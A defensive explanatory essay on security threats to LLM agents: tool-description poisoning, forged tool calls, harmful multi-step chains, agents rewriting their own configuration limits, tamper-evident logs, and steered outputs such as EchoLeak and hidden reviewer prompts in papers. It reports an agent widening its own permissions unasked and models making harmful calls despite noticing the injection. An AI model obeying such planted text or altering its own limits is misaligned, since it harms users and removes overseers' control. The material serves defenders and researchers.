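Attack success depended mostly on the model. The attacks succeeded 49.7 per cent of the time against Amazon's Nova Pro and 0.4 per cent of the time against Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 8 of 530 cases and explicitly refused in 223, citing the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes correctly described the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call, which is a reason to judge a model by its actions rather than its commentary.

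The choice of framework usually made little difference, with nine of the 12 having attack success rates between 23 and 26 per cent. A review of their code found no deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions in any of the 12, but two blocked some attacks incidentally. Pydantic AI, at 16.6 per cent, rejects tools with duplicate names, and AG2, at 4.6 per cent, restricts how tools run. Changing the model, by contrast, could have made the attack very rare or very common. Shaikh and Montaruli also tested a scanner that looks for suspicious wording. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios, along with 7.2 per cent of 125 harmless descriptions.

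Newer models resist some kinds of malicious tool better than older ones, but not every kind. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studies WebMCP, a way for websites to offer tools to visiting agents, and compares the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacks' average success rate fell from about 39 to 30 per cent in the five tests that relied on misleading descriptions, but only from 100 to 97 per cent in the two that relied on a malicious tool simply being present.

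Skill files are harder to judge than tool descriptions because their purpose is to tell the agent what to do. *Skill-Inject* (2026), a benchmark built on 23 skills, separates 30 plainly harmful instructions from 41 that could be legitimate or harmful depending on the situation. For example, an instruction to upload a copy of every finished document might be a company's backup policy, or an attacker might have added it to steal the documents.

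### How common are poisoned tools?

Between July and October 2026, the security vendor Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source software components, including MCP servers, agent skills and ordinary packages from npm and PyPI, the main public collections for JavaScript and Python. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Ox found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22 per cent of the MCP servers it had flagged as suspicious. It found a more traditional technique, code that runs as soon as someone installs or loads the software, in 16 per cent. Among flagged skills, 26 per cent contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, 0 per cent contained code that runs on installation or loading, and 44 per cent contained instructions to send data out.

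These are a vendor's figures, and they describe only the flagged items. They suggest that attackers who target skills prefer instructions to code, but they don't show that 22 per cent of MCP servers are poisoned. Another vendor, Snyk, found far more skills with security issues than skills confirmed to contain malicious instructions. It scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace, and found at least one critical security issue in 534 (13.4 per cent). Human reviewers confirmed malicious instructions in 76 (1.9 per cent).

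Ox also found that about 67 per cent of the MCP servers ran on their publisher's own machines, where customers can't verify the code. Security specialists often worry about a "rug pull", in which a supplier changes a tool after users have approved it. Comparing versions is the obvious precaution, but there was no clean version to compare for the 82 per cent of servers that were already malicious in the first version Ox saw.

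### The right tool with the wrong argument

The stranger in the kettle example needed a way to get his text into another customer's ticket. An attacker who controls the description of the outside supplier's parcel-tracking tool has one, because the harness loads that description for every ticket. The attacker can add a false rule that refunds for returned parcels must go through a particular clearing account. When the assistant handles the kettle, it picks the correct tool, order and amount for the refund, but takes the destination from the false rule.

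Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, tested attacks of this type with tools from 45 real MCP servers. They added a poisoned tool to each server's list, gave the agent an ordinary request and recorded which tool calls it wrote. The poisoned tool never ran. Its description contained instructions to misuse a legitimate tool, so blocking calls to the poisoned tool would not have stopped the attack.

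Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded in 36.5 per cent of valid trials on average. Attacks that changed an argument of a call the user had requested, such as the recipient of an e-mail, succeeded most often, at 46.7 per cent. Attacks that got the agent to make an unrelated call, such as reading a private key before creating a file, succeeded in 26.7 or 36.7 per cent of trials, depending on what triggered them. Wang and colleagues think the altered argument is harder to notice because the call still matches what the user wanted.

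As with Claude in Chrome's clicks, an approval prompt doesn't help if it leaves out the altered detail. An employee who sees "issue refund for order 4417" will approve it because the refund is due. Zhu and Wang describe a similar case in which a user asks for an entry of 23.50 and the agent prepares one for 2350. The amount is the only sign of the error, since the tool and the date are right.

*MCPTox* found that more capable models were often easier to mislead, apparently because they follow instructions better. Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised the attack success rate against one small model, Qwen3-8b, from 14.0 to 41.8 per cent. Even the most cautious model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, explicitly refused less than 3 per cent of the time. The low attack success rates that Shaikh and Montaruli measured for the latest Claude models suggest that this pattern isn't permanent. The two experiments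 used different attacks and different definitions of success, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but hundreds of explicit refusals by one model are a real change. An organisation that runs an older or cheaper model can't assume that its model has improved in the same way.

### Tool calls that no model made

All of these attacks work by persuading the model. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, founders of a company called Stealth, presented a group of flaws that attackers can exploit without persuading the model. They named the pattern CoreBreak and found it in software from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Vercel.

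The Hacker News (2026) described software that executed tool calls without checking that a model had written them. The software treated data shaped like a model's tool call, or like a person's approval of one, as genuine. In several cases the model never ran, so the system prompt and the model's own caution had no effect.

The flaws required very different starting positions.

| Software | What an attacker already needed | What the software failed to check |
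|---|---|---|
| AWS's Bedrock AgentCore harness | A login that allowed him to send requests to the harness | Whether a tool call came from the model or from the caller |
| Google's Agent Development Kit for Python | The ability to change or add to the agent's session history | Whether an approval matched the call awaiting it |
| Vercel's harness packages for Codex and OpenCode | Untrusted code already running in a Linux sandbox, during a session with access to outside tools | Whether the model had made the call |

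In the most direct case, a flaw in an AWS service let a logged-in user run tools while bypassing the model "and associated security controls", according to the company's security bulletin, *CVE-2026-18830* (2026). The user could reach only the tools configured for the harness. AWS fixed the service by 31 July 2026, and customers didn't have to do anything.

The flaw in Google's kit concerned the approval state. Developers can mark a tool as needing a person's confirmation, and the kit holds the call until the person confirms. NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, lists three things the kit didn't check: that the tool belonged to the agent, that it needed confirmation, and that the confirmed arguments matched the original call. So an attacker who could write to the session history could forge the approval. Google added the checks in version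 2.5.0, released on 16 July. The same release fixed another flaw, which let a user's message trigger a tool without the model in an optional mode for resuming interrupted work.

In Vercel's packages, a component that relays tool requests out of the sandbox identified trusted programs by a sign that other code could imitate. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail*, which covers the Codex package, a malicious software package inside the sandbox could then look up secrets or start deployments outside it. The corrected relay accepts a request only if it matches a short-lived, single-use authorisation for a call that the model was seen to make. NVD describes the same fix for OpenCode.

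Someone who could only e-mail the support assistant could not use any of these routes. These routes would matter more if the shop gave its employees a login to the harness, because an employee could then issue refunds without the model reading the refund policy. Only a limit inside the refund tool would still apply.

One part of the problem is still in dispute. The researchers say that AgentCore's harness is built on Strands, AWS's open-source agent kit, whose Python version has a similar shortcut. The Hacker News found the shortcut still in the code on 5 August. Someone proposed removing it in April, but the proposal was closed in June without being adopted. According to Ingber and Ivgi, AWS considers this the customer's responsibility. AWS responded by changing the documentation. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* now warns that whoever writes a tool call into the history "chooses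 the tool and its arguments outright", and tells developers not to build the history from sources they don't control.

AWS's position is reasonable, because an application that never lets outsiders write to the history isn't exposed. But the arrangement relies on every developer having read the warning. Even with forged calls removed, a forged tool result elsewhere in the history can still mislead the model, as AWS acknowledges in the same documentation.

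The vendors don't say in their advisories whether anyone exploited the flaws before the fixes, and the researchers haven't published their demonstration code. The fixes only verify where a call came from. In the grinder case, the refund call came from a genuine model turn, so it would have passed all the new checks.

### Permitted calls that cause harm together

Even a call with the right origin and reasonable arguments may be harmful because of the calls before it. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the AGATE gate, describe an agent that follows a maintenance guide's instructions to read a "deployment check" value from a local file and put it in a DNS record, part of the public directory that connects internet names to machines. Both steps are routine, but the value is the server's password for another service, and anyone who controls the domain can now read it. The agent had permission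 to read the file and update the record, but nobody had given it permission to publish the file's contents.

Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *STAC*, tested such sequences systematically. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to do three things:

1. Compress an important document into an archive to save space.
2. Delete the original, since the archive contains a copy.
3. Delete all archives, because the disk is nearly full.

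The first two requests are sensible housekeeping. The third destroys the last copy of the document, although people clear out old archives every day.

The researchers used language models to plan chains of two to six tool calls, and ran each chain in a simulated environment to confirm it worked. Every call except the last had to be harmless by itself. This produced 483 cases in areas such as banking, travel and office work. On average, the eight agents they tested completed the harmful final step in 91.2 per cent of cases, and only one was below 90 per cent. An extra instruction to weigh harms and benefits before each call lowered the rate by at most 28.8 percentage points on the first attempt.

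The 91.2 per cent is strong evidence that the agents judged the final request without considering what the earlier ones had done to the files, but it isn't an estimate of how often a stranger's e-mail would succeed. Li and colleagues gave the agents a prepared conversation in which the earlier steps had already happened, rather than having them carry out those steps, and then had up to three turns to obtain the last one. The attacker also spoke to the agent directly, as its user, and knew exactly which tools and data it had. Attackers without that knowledge did much worse.

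Attackers can also split a harmful chain of actions across separate skills. In *CompoSkill* (2026), one skill exposes sensitive information, a second passes it along, and a third sends it out or runs a dangerous command. Each skill passes a security scanner on its own. Agents running DeepSeek-V4 in the Nanobot harness assembled the chain in 64.1 per cent of trials and produced the harmful effect in 45.6 per cent. GPT-5.4 assembled such chains less often. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026) describes a related attack that makes a small, harmless-looking edit to each of several skills. The edits cause harm only when the skills run together.

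The shop could create this problem while fixing another. Suppose it sends refunds only to the card on file, which stops the stranger from entering his own account. Some customers' cards have expired, so the shop also gives the assistant a tool for replacing the card on an order. A stranger whose text can influence both calls could first get the assistant to replace the card with his own, and then to issue the refund. The refund would still go to the card on file, so it would follow the new rule. To block it, the refund tool would have to check whether the card had just been changed, and at whose request.

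## What follows when an agent's own limits and records can be altered?

The rule that refunds go only to the card on file protects the shop as long as nobody can change the rule. An attacker who can edit the assistant's settings file can delete that rule, and then doesn't need to trick the model into replacing a card. The settings file is a control mechanism, as are approval steps, filters and logs. Altering one of them affects every later decision that depends on it.

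### What a control is worth

A customer who misleads the model gets one refund at a time. Suppose instead that someone raises the support assistant's limit from $200 to $2,000 per ticket. At 500 tickets a day, the most the shop can lose rises from $100,000 to $1 million a day, and it stays there until somebody notices. The value of a control is the sum of the losses it prevents:

*V* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*A<sub>i</sub>* − *B<sub>i</sub>*)

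Here *i* indexes the later decisions that the control affects. *B<sub>i</sub>* is the most the owner can lose on decision *i* while the control is intact, and *A<sub>i</sub>* is the most he can lose once someone has altered the control. Each of the day's 500 tickets adds $1,800, for a total of $900,000.

The sum should include only losses that no other control would prevent. If the refund tool separately caps each refund at the price of the order, and orders average $30, raising the limit to $2,000 changes very little. The total helps the shop decide, before anything is stolen, how carefully to protect the setting.

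An altered configuration outlasts the agent that was running at the time and affects every agent that shares it, according to *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, an entry in the catalogue of attack techniques kept by MITRE, a US non-profit. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a May 2026 attack that compromised about 323 npm packages. The attackers' code changed the settings of programming agents so that it would run again in later sessions. Clearing the agent's conversation history or replacing the model would not have removed the code.

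### What each control needs

Controls mostly need integrity, but what that means differs from one control to the next.

| Control | Example at the shop | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy file | The $200 limit | Only the shop can change it |
| Sandbox boundary | The one folder where the assistant's programs may write | Nothing inside the sandbox can move it |
| Approval step | An employee confirms refunds above $50 | The employee sees the real call, and the harness runs that same call |
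| Filter | A rule that flags a third refund in a month | Only the shop can change it, and customers preferably don't know it |
| Log | The record of refunds and refusals | Nobody can change old entries unnoticed, and no event is missing |

Organisations often set policy in layers. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes settings for the user, the project and the whole organisation, with spending ceilings and data rules at the top that no project can override. If the shop put its refund limit in the top layer, an employee couldn't loosen it. But this protects the limit from the assistant only if the assistant can't write to that layer.

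### When an agent can write its own limits

Many harnesses give the agent a tool for changing its own configuration, which is useful when a user wants to turn on a feature or schedule a job. It becomes a fault when the same tool can also change the settings that are supposed to contain the agent. Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, describe an incident in Dispach, their own harness. A user wanted a new file, but the agent wasn't allowed to save anything in the home directory. Although nobody had asked it to widen its permissions, the agent added that directory to its list of permitted locations and then saved the file.

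Hossain and Mahmud divide settings into three classes. The first determines what the agent can do, such as which tools are on. The second determines its scope, meaning where it may act and who may reach it. The third controls enforcement and includes the list of forbidden commands. Under their rule, an agent may change only settings in the first class.

To test the rule, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Luna requests that could be met by changing a protected setting. Half named the change, and half described only a goal. In one of the goal-only requests, the owner wanted to reach the agent from a laptop on the same Wi-Fi. The most direct way was to open the agent to other machines on the network, and the model did so in 5 of 6 attempts when nothing prevented it. The table shows how many requests ended with a protected value in the settings file.

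| Protection | Request described a goal | Request named the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Prompt forbidding changes to the named settings | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Prompt forbidding the effects | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| Both prompts | 3 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Check in the configuration tool | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Each prompt worked only against requests that shared its vocabulary, but the check worked in every case because it compares the setting with a list, regardless of how the request is phrased. Across both main models and two versions of the check, the models tried to change a protected setting in 65 of 167 cases and never succeeded. The check didn't noticeably reduce legitimate changes.

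The experiment used only six wordings of each type, so the percentages are rough. The check also covers only one tool. An agent that can run shell commands can rewrite the file directly, and the rule allows the agent to turn on a shell. The list of protected settings was also incomplete and has grown from six fields to nine categories since the experiment. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports that all three agents it examined could rewrite their own settings in bypass mode.

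Hossain and Mahmud's check blocks protected changes even when the owner asks for them in the conversation, because the tool can't distinguish the owner from a stranger whose message arrived through another channel. The owner has to edit the file himself, which is inconvenient, but otherwise a stranger's message could get the agent to accept more messages from strangers.

Vendors have fixed the same kind of fault in widely used products. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59532*, some versions of OpenAI's Codex could treat a folder chosen by the model as the sandbox's writable area. This risked file changes and commands outside the user's project, and GitHub rated the flaw 8.6 out of 10. Codex now sets the boundary from the folder where the user started the session, which the model's output can't change. In Claude Code, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-25725*, malicious software inside the sandbox could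 create a settings file that took effect outside it, a flaw GitHub rated 7.7.

Microsoft's programming editor, Visual Studio Code, relies on the user instead. According to its release notes, *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), its agent could previously edit configuration files without asking. The agent now needs the user's confirmation by default to edit files in common system folders, many configuration files and anything outside the project.

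### What makes an approval meaningful

Confirmation helps only if the person sees what he is approving. Suppose an employee has to confirm every refund above $50, and the assistant summarizes the grinder case as "item returned, refund due". The employee will approve the refund because the summary repeats the customer's lie.

The harness can build a better request without the model. It takes the action and the target from the pending tool call, which would pay $180 to the card used for a particular order. It looks up the reason in the returns desk's records, which show no return. It can include the customer's e-mail underneath, labelled as the customer's claim. The employee then sees the contradiction that the model missed. This works only if the assistant can't edit the returns desk's records. Otherwise, a misled model could add the missing return first, and the employee would see a false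 record from a trusted source.

The harness must also run exactly the call that the employee approved. In Zhang's Agent libOS, permission to send out sensitive data covers one sender, one recipient, one payload and particular versions of the source data. The permission can be used only once, and the system checks these details again just before sending. A person's approval can't replace a permission that the agent lacks. If the assistant's account can't pay suppliers, a confused employee can't authorise a payment by clicking "yes".

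A button marked "always allow" changes the policy for later calls that the employee hasn't seen, so it needs the same protection as the settings file. Visual Studio Code shows which rule approved a command automatically and lets the user edit that rule. Microsoft found that people had been turning on automatic approval for every tool without thinking through the consequences, some because they wrongly believed another feature required it. The company added a warning, renamed the setting and didn't carry over anyone's old choice. Even a well-designed approval request needs a reviewer with time to read it, and an attacker may try to use up that time.

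### What a log has to record

The grinder refund looked like any other in the shop's log. Jin and colleagues list this problem, where nobody can determine which tool call or decision caused a failure, among the threats to an agent system.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a list of the fields an audit record needs: the agent, the person who authorised the action, the data used and its sensitivity, the operation, the result of the policy check, and the time. The system should write the record when the event happens rather than reconstruct it at the end of the job. In the grinder case, the record would also need to identify the customer's e-mail and the order record that the model had read. An investigator could then see that the order record showed no return and that the only evidence of a return came from the customer.

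The entry should also identify the version of the settings in force. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that a programming session can produce a finished code change without ever loading its rules, and that the change itself does not show whether the rules applied. Similarly, a $180 refund looks the same whether the limit that day was $200 or $2,000.

Harnesses that condense a long context create another gap, because they may drop the refund policy from the window. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes recording which instructions and identifiers each condensation kept or dropped. These records stay small because they point to the full text instead of copying it. The shop would store about 2.6 megabytes of them a day, plus the original texts, assuming ten events per ticket and the 512 bytes per event that the paper cites from earlier work.

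The log should also record refused attempts. Hossain and Mahmud ran an earlier test with six hostile web pages and saw no harmful actions, but the models had never attempted any, so the result was not evidence that the safeguard worked.

### A chain of three entries

A complete log is of little use if an intruder can edit it afterwards. A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash function turns any text into a short value called a digest, and any change to the text almost certainly changes the digest. In a chain, each digest also depends on the one before it:

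*h<sub>i</sub>* = *H*(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ‖ *e<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *e<sub>i</sub>* is the new entry, *h*<sub>*i*−1</sub> is the previous digest, and ‖ means that the software joins the two before applying the hash function *H*. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version that uses a fixed starting value for the first entry. A checking program recalculates the whole chain and reports the first digest that doesn't match.

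A toy function shows how this works. It multiplies the previous digest by 7, adds the amount refunded, and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 111, and the log contains refunds of $30, $180 and $60.

| Entry | Calculation | Digest | Digest if entry 2 says $18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: $30 | 7 × 111 + 30 = 807 | 807 | 807 |
| 2: $180 | 7 × 807 + 180 = 5,829 | 829 | 667 |
| 3: $60 | 7 × 829 + 60 = 5,863 | 863 | 729 |

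Suppose the grinder customer has an accomplice at the shop who changes $180 to $18 in entry 2. The checking program calculates a digest of 667 for that entry, finds 829 in the log and reports the mismatch. If the accomplice replaces 829 with 667, the mismatch moves to entry 3. If he deletes entry 2, entry 3 no longer fits the digest of entry 1.

The toy function would be useless in practice because entry 2 would have the same digest with a refund of $1,180 as with one of $180. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has found two texts with the same digest.

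The accomplice can still recalculate the digests from entry 2 onwards and store 667 and 729. The chain is then consistent, and only someone who had kept the old final digest, 863, would notice. He could also delete entry 3. *BioFirewall* (2026) explains that the beginning of a valid chain is also a valid chain, so the shortened log looks like one that ended earlier. The shop therefore has to keep the latest digest and the number of entries somewhere the accomplice can't reach.

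According to *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by language models, how often a system sends a digest of its log to an outside service determines how much history it could lose before anyone notices. If the shop sends one once a day, an intruder could rewrite up to a day of refunds before the next one goes out. For high-risk systems, the paper suggests sending a digest after every privileged action. Li's OpenClaw PRISM combines periodic digests with a secret key, so that someone who can edit the log but doesn't have the key can't calculate valid new codes.

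### Events that never reached the log

A hash chain protects only the entries in it, so if the harness never records a refund, every digest still matches. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that a harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a more elaborate recorder but explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

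Entries can also disappear without an attacker. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* reports that 9.66 per cent of records were silently lost when two processes wrote to the log at once, and 31.32 per cent when eight did. Storage can fail as well. OpenClaw PRISM keeps enforcing its rules if part of its logging stops working, which avoids an interruption but may leave some actions unrecorded. A shop that preferred complete records could suspend refunds until the log worked again, but then anyone who could break the log could also stop refunds.

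The shop's payment service already keeps an independent record of every refund, which an employee can compare with the assistant's log each evening. A refund that appears only in the payment service's record shows that the log is incomplete, and one that appears only in the log may be fabricated. The comparison can't recover the e-mail that led to an unlogged refund or reveal a false reply to a customer, because the payment service doesn't handle those messages.

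## When does a wrong output count as a security failure?

Suppose the support assistant tells a customer to return a kettle to an address that has nothing to do with the shop. The model may have made the address up, as language models sometimes do, or an attacker may have planted it in the description of the parcel-tracking tool to collect the parcels. The reply could be identical in both cases, and the customer loses her kettle either way.

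The shop still has good reason to distinguish ordinary errors from attacks. The OWASP AI Exchange describes being wrong as "part of the game" for machine learning models. If 1 per cent of the assistant's 500 daily replies were wrong, a shop that treated each one as an attack would open five investigations a day. Ordinary errors also benefit nobody in particular, whereas an attacker picks an error that benefits him, repeats it, and changes his wording when the shop blocks it.

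### Defining output integrity by cause

An output has integrity if it reflects the legitimate task and sources rather than an attacker's wishes. This depends on what caused the output, not on whether it is true. Suppose a customer asks which descaler to use in his coffee machine, and the maker of one descaler has hidden an instruction on its product page telling AI systems to recommend it. If the system recommends that descaler because of the instruction, the output lacks integrity, even if the descaler is a good choice for the machine.

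| | Nobody interfered | The hidden instruction decided the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice | Normal service | The recommended descaler happens to be the best one |
| Bad advice | An ordinary model error | The customer buys an inferior product |

When a maker steers the model into recommending its product and the advice happens to be good, the customer loses nothing. Output integrity has still failed, because the maker would have got the same recommendation for a product that ruins coffee machines.

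Every source influences the output, and many sources have an interest in it. The maker wrote the product page to sell descaler, and the shop wants the assistant to read it. The definition therefore works only if someone has decided what each source may contribute. The page may supply the price and the ingredients, but it may not give the assistant orders. Exaggerated praise that any visitor can read is ordinary advertising, and customers know to discount it. Some cases will remain unclear, such as a page that openly addresses AI systems.

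The shop can test the cause by running the same request several times with the suspect text and several times without it. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the share of runs that give the suspect result when the text is present, and *p*<sub>0</sub> the share when it is absent. If the text never works against its author, the proportion of suspect results that it caused is

(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / *p*<sub>1</sub>

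If the assistant recommends the descaler in 80 per cent of runs with the hidden instruction and 20 per cent of runs without it, the instruction caused three quarters of the recommendations made when it was present, but the calculation doesn't identify which ones.

### Why the text may look the same

Experiments on academic peer review show that a steered text may differ little from an honest one. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) compared AI reviews of 1,441 papers with AI reviews of the same papers after researchers hid an instruction to be positive and mention no negatives. The average rating rose by about 0.35 points to 7.21. The vocabulary was nearly the same, and the topics covered hardly changed, with differences of 0.0003 for strengths and 0.0010 for weaknesses on a measure where 0 means identical. An editor reading one of these reviews would have had little chance of noticing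 the interference, although a stronger effect on the score might have left clearer traces.

You can't tell the cause of an error from its size either. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers. With no hidden instruction, Llama-3.3-70B rated papers from one conference 2.43 points higher than the human reviewers had, while GPT-5.4 rated papers from another 0.54 points lower. A lenient model that nobody has manipulated can therefore be further from human judgement than one steered by a hidden instruction.

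*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) found that simple hidden instructions could raise acceptance to 100 per cent, but that many models already accepted more than 95 per cent of papers without them. If an instruction raises a model's acceptance rate from 95 to 100 per cent, it causes only 5 per cent of the acceptances, and the model would have accepted the other papers anyway. If a stricter model accepted 20 per cent of papers on their merits, an instruction that raised the rate to 100 per cent would cause 80 per cent of the acceptances.

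### Output that software runs or displays

A program may act on a model's output before anyone has read it. Improper output handling is the failure to check or neutralise that output before passing it to other software. The same sentence can be harmless as plain text and dangerous elsewhere:

- A command shell runs it as code.
- A database runs it as a query.
- A browser treats it as part of a web page and may run a script inside it.
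- A chat window turns it into a link, or loads an image from an address it contains.

Suppose the shop's employees check the assistant's draft replies on an internal web page. A customer includes a piece of script in his e-mail, and the assistant quotes the e-mail accurately in its draft. If the page inserts the draft as web code, the employee's browser may run the customer's script with the employee's login. The fault is in the page, so a better model wouldn't fix it.

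In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an outsider also steered the text that the software displayed. Copilot answers employees' questions using their e-mail, files and chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how his team at Aim Security found the weakness. In outline, the attack worked like this:

1. An outsider sent an employee an e-mail containing instructions, worded as if for a human reader.
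2. The employee later asked Copilot about something else, and Copilot retrieved the e-mail along with internal documents.
3. The model wrote an answer that included the address of an image. The address contained confidential text from the context window.
4. The chat page tried to load the image, and that request carried the confidential text to the outsider's server.

The employee didn't have to click anything, and the researchers got past three of Microsoft's defenses. The e-mail passed the filter for planted instructions because it never mentioned AI. The rule that removed outside links from answers missed an alternative way of writing links. The page could load images only from a list of approved sites, but a Microsoft Teams service on that list would fetch outside addresses on request. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) connects the link stage of the attack to the category that OWASP's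 2023 list called "insecure output handling".

Aim Security reported EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public announcement on 11 June. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in real attacks. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a production system. That claim is too broad, since Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia claims more narrowly that EchoLeak was the first such attack in a major AI application to need no specific action by the user.

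The flaw's official classification now concerns output. In August 2025, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a Spanish agency's copy of the vulnerability record, still listed it under command injection. The later version in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) uses a category for special elements in "output used by a downstream component". This category fits the attack well, because the data left the company when the chat page interpreted the answer.

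Specialists disagree about how much the attack affected integrity. Ravia writes that it completely compromised the integrity of Copilot's data. In the GCVE record, Microsoft rates the integrity impact as low (9.3 out of 10 overall) and NIST rates it as none (7.5 overall). These ratings are reasonable if integrity refers to stored information, since the attacker changed no document. But the attacker determined part of Copilot's answer, so output integrity failed. This failure mattered because it led to a loss of confidentiality, which both Microsoft and NIST rate as high.

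### Output that another model reads

Developers increasingly pass one model's output to another. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that the second model may be a safety filter or another agent. The filter then reads text that an attacker has already influenced, possibly with the filter in mind.

Passing text between agents can also hide where a claim came from. Suppose the shop splits the assistant's work between an agent that summarises e-mails and an agent that issues refunds. The grinder customer writes that the returns desk has confirmed his return. If the summary reads "customer claims that the grinder is back", the refund agent can still tell that the claim came from the customer. If it reads "return confirmed, refund due", the refund agent receives the customer's lie as a statement from the shop's own software, and may act on it even if it would not act on a customer's e-mail.

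Whether a second agent makes the shop safer depends on three probabilities. Let *d* be the chance that the refund agent would act on the lie if it read the e-mail directly, *s* the chance that the summary repeats the lie as fact, and *r* the chance that the refund agent acts on such a summary. If an attack can succeed only through the summary, splitting the work makes matters worse when

*s* × *r* > *d*

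In an invented example, *d* is 2 per cent, *s* is 20 per cent and *r* is 60 per cent. The two agents together pay out on 12 per cent of false notes, six times as many as one agent would. If all 500 notes in the day's queue were false and each was for $200, the expected loss would rise from $2,000 with one agent to $12,000 with two. If the summariser repeated the lie only 2 per cent of the time, the expected loss with two agents would be $1,200.

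Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that one compromised agent can spread an attacker's aims throughout a network of agents that trust one another. Chu sorted 116 papers by the part of the system they concerned and how long an attack took to have its effect. Some papers fitted several categories, which gave 144 entries. Only nine entries, or 6.3 per cent, covered the slower kinds of attack on coordination between agents, on outside suppliers or on governance. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested them. Chu did the sorting alone, so individual counts may be slightly off, but small corrections wouldn't change the finding that few entries covered these attacks.

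Chu also argues that a protection in one layer can't detect an attack confined to another. A filter on the shop's incoming e-mail would miss an attack that existed only in the messages between the two agents. It could still catch the grinder customer's note, which arrives by e-mail before it reaches the summary.

### Output that a person relies on

A person can notice that an answer looks odd but usually can't see what steered it. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers they had posted on arXiv, a public archive. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 such papers, one more than the newspaper. The instructions were in white text or tiny letters that people wouldn't see but software would read.

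| Type of hidden instruction | Papers |
|---|---|
| Write a positive review | 10 |
| Recommend acceptance | 3 |
| Both | 2 |
| A detailed outline, with strengths to praise and minor weaknesses to mention | 3 |

Lin found no such papers on four other preprint sites and considers the 18 a minimum. Authors could hide an instruction in the version they submit for review, which the public usually can't see, and remove it before posting the paper. The count also doesn't measure how many reviews the instructions changed.

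One author planned to withdraw a paper, while another defended the instruction as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because a real trap would not help the person who sets it. It could, for example, tell the model to review a different paper, but all the instructions Lin found favoured the authors. The wording was so similar that some authors may have copied it, so Lin does not accuse them all of deliberate fraud and calls the use of such instructions a "questionable research practice". The organisers of ICLR 2026, a major AI conference, went further and classified it as research misconduct, according to Li and colleagues.

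The effect of a hidden instruction depends on the model and on what the reviewer asks it. Li and colleagues used a custom font to make an instruction look like an ordinary copyright line to human readers, while software still extracted the instruction. It raised a substantial share of low-scoring papers to ratings high enough for acceptance, but its effect varied sharply between model families. In Lin's tests, hidden instructions changed nothing when the user explicitly asked for criticism. A reviewer who asks for an overall verdict is therefore easier to mislead than one who asks for the paper's weaknesses.

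Companies have tried to steer recommendations too. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in e-mail traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, intended to make assistants favour the company behind them. The companies had put the links behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt combined a request for a summary with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, which could affect later conversations.

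These instructions have an advantage over text hidden in a web page because the user's click puts them in the box where the user normally types, so nothing obvious marks them as someone else's words. All the companies were real businesses, including one that sold security products, and some had used ready-made tools that promised more mentions in AI answers. Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes. It found that results varied between assistants and over time, and that several techniques reported earlier no longer worked on Copilot.

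### Is steered content a security matter?

A biased review or recommendation involves no stolen password or forbidden tool call. There are good arguments for leaving such cases to the people who work on model quality.

One difficulty is that nobody can put a limit on the harm from a wrong output. The shop knows that a misused refund tool can cost it at most $200 per ticket. Microsoft imagines a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions because an assistant with a planted memory recommended the supplier. A student who reads the same recommendation while writing an essay loses nothing. A security team can't rank the flaw by urgency if the loss depends entirely on what the reader does next.

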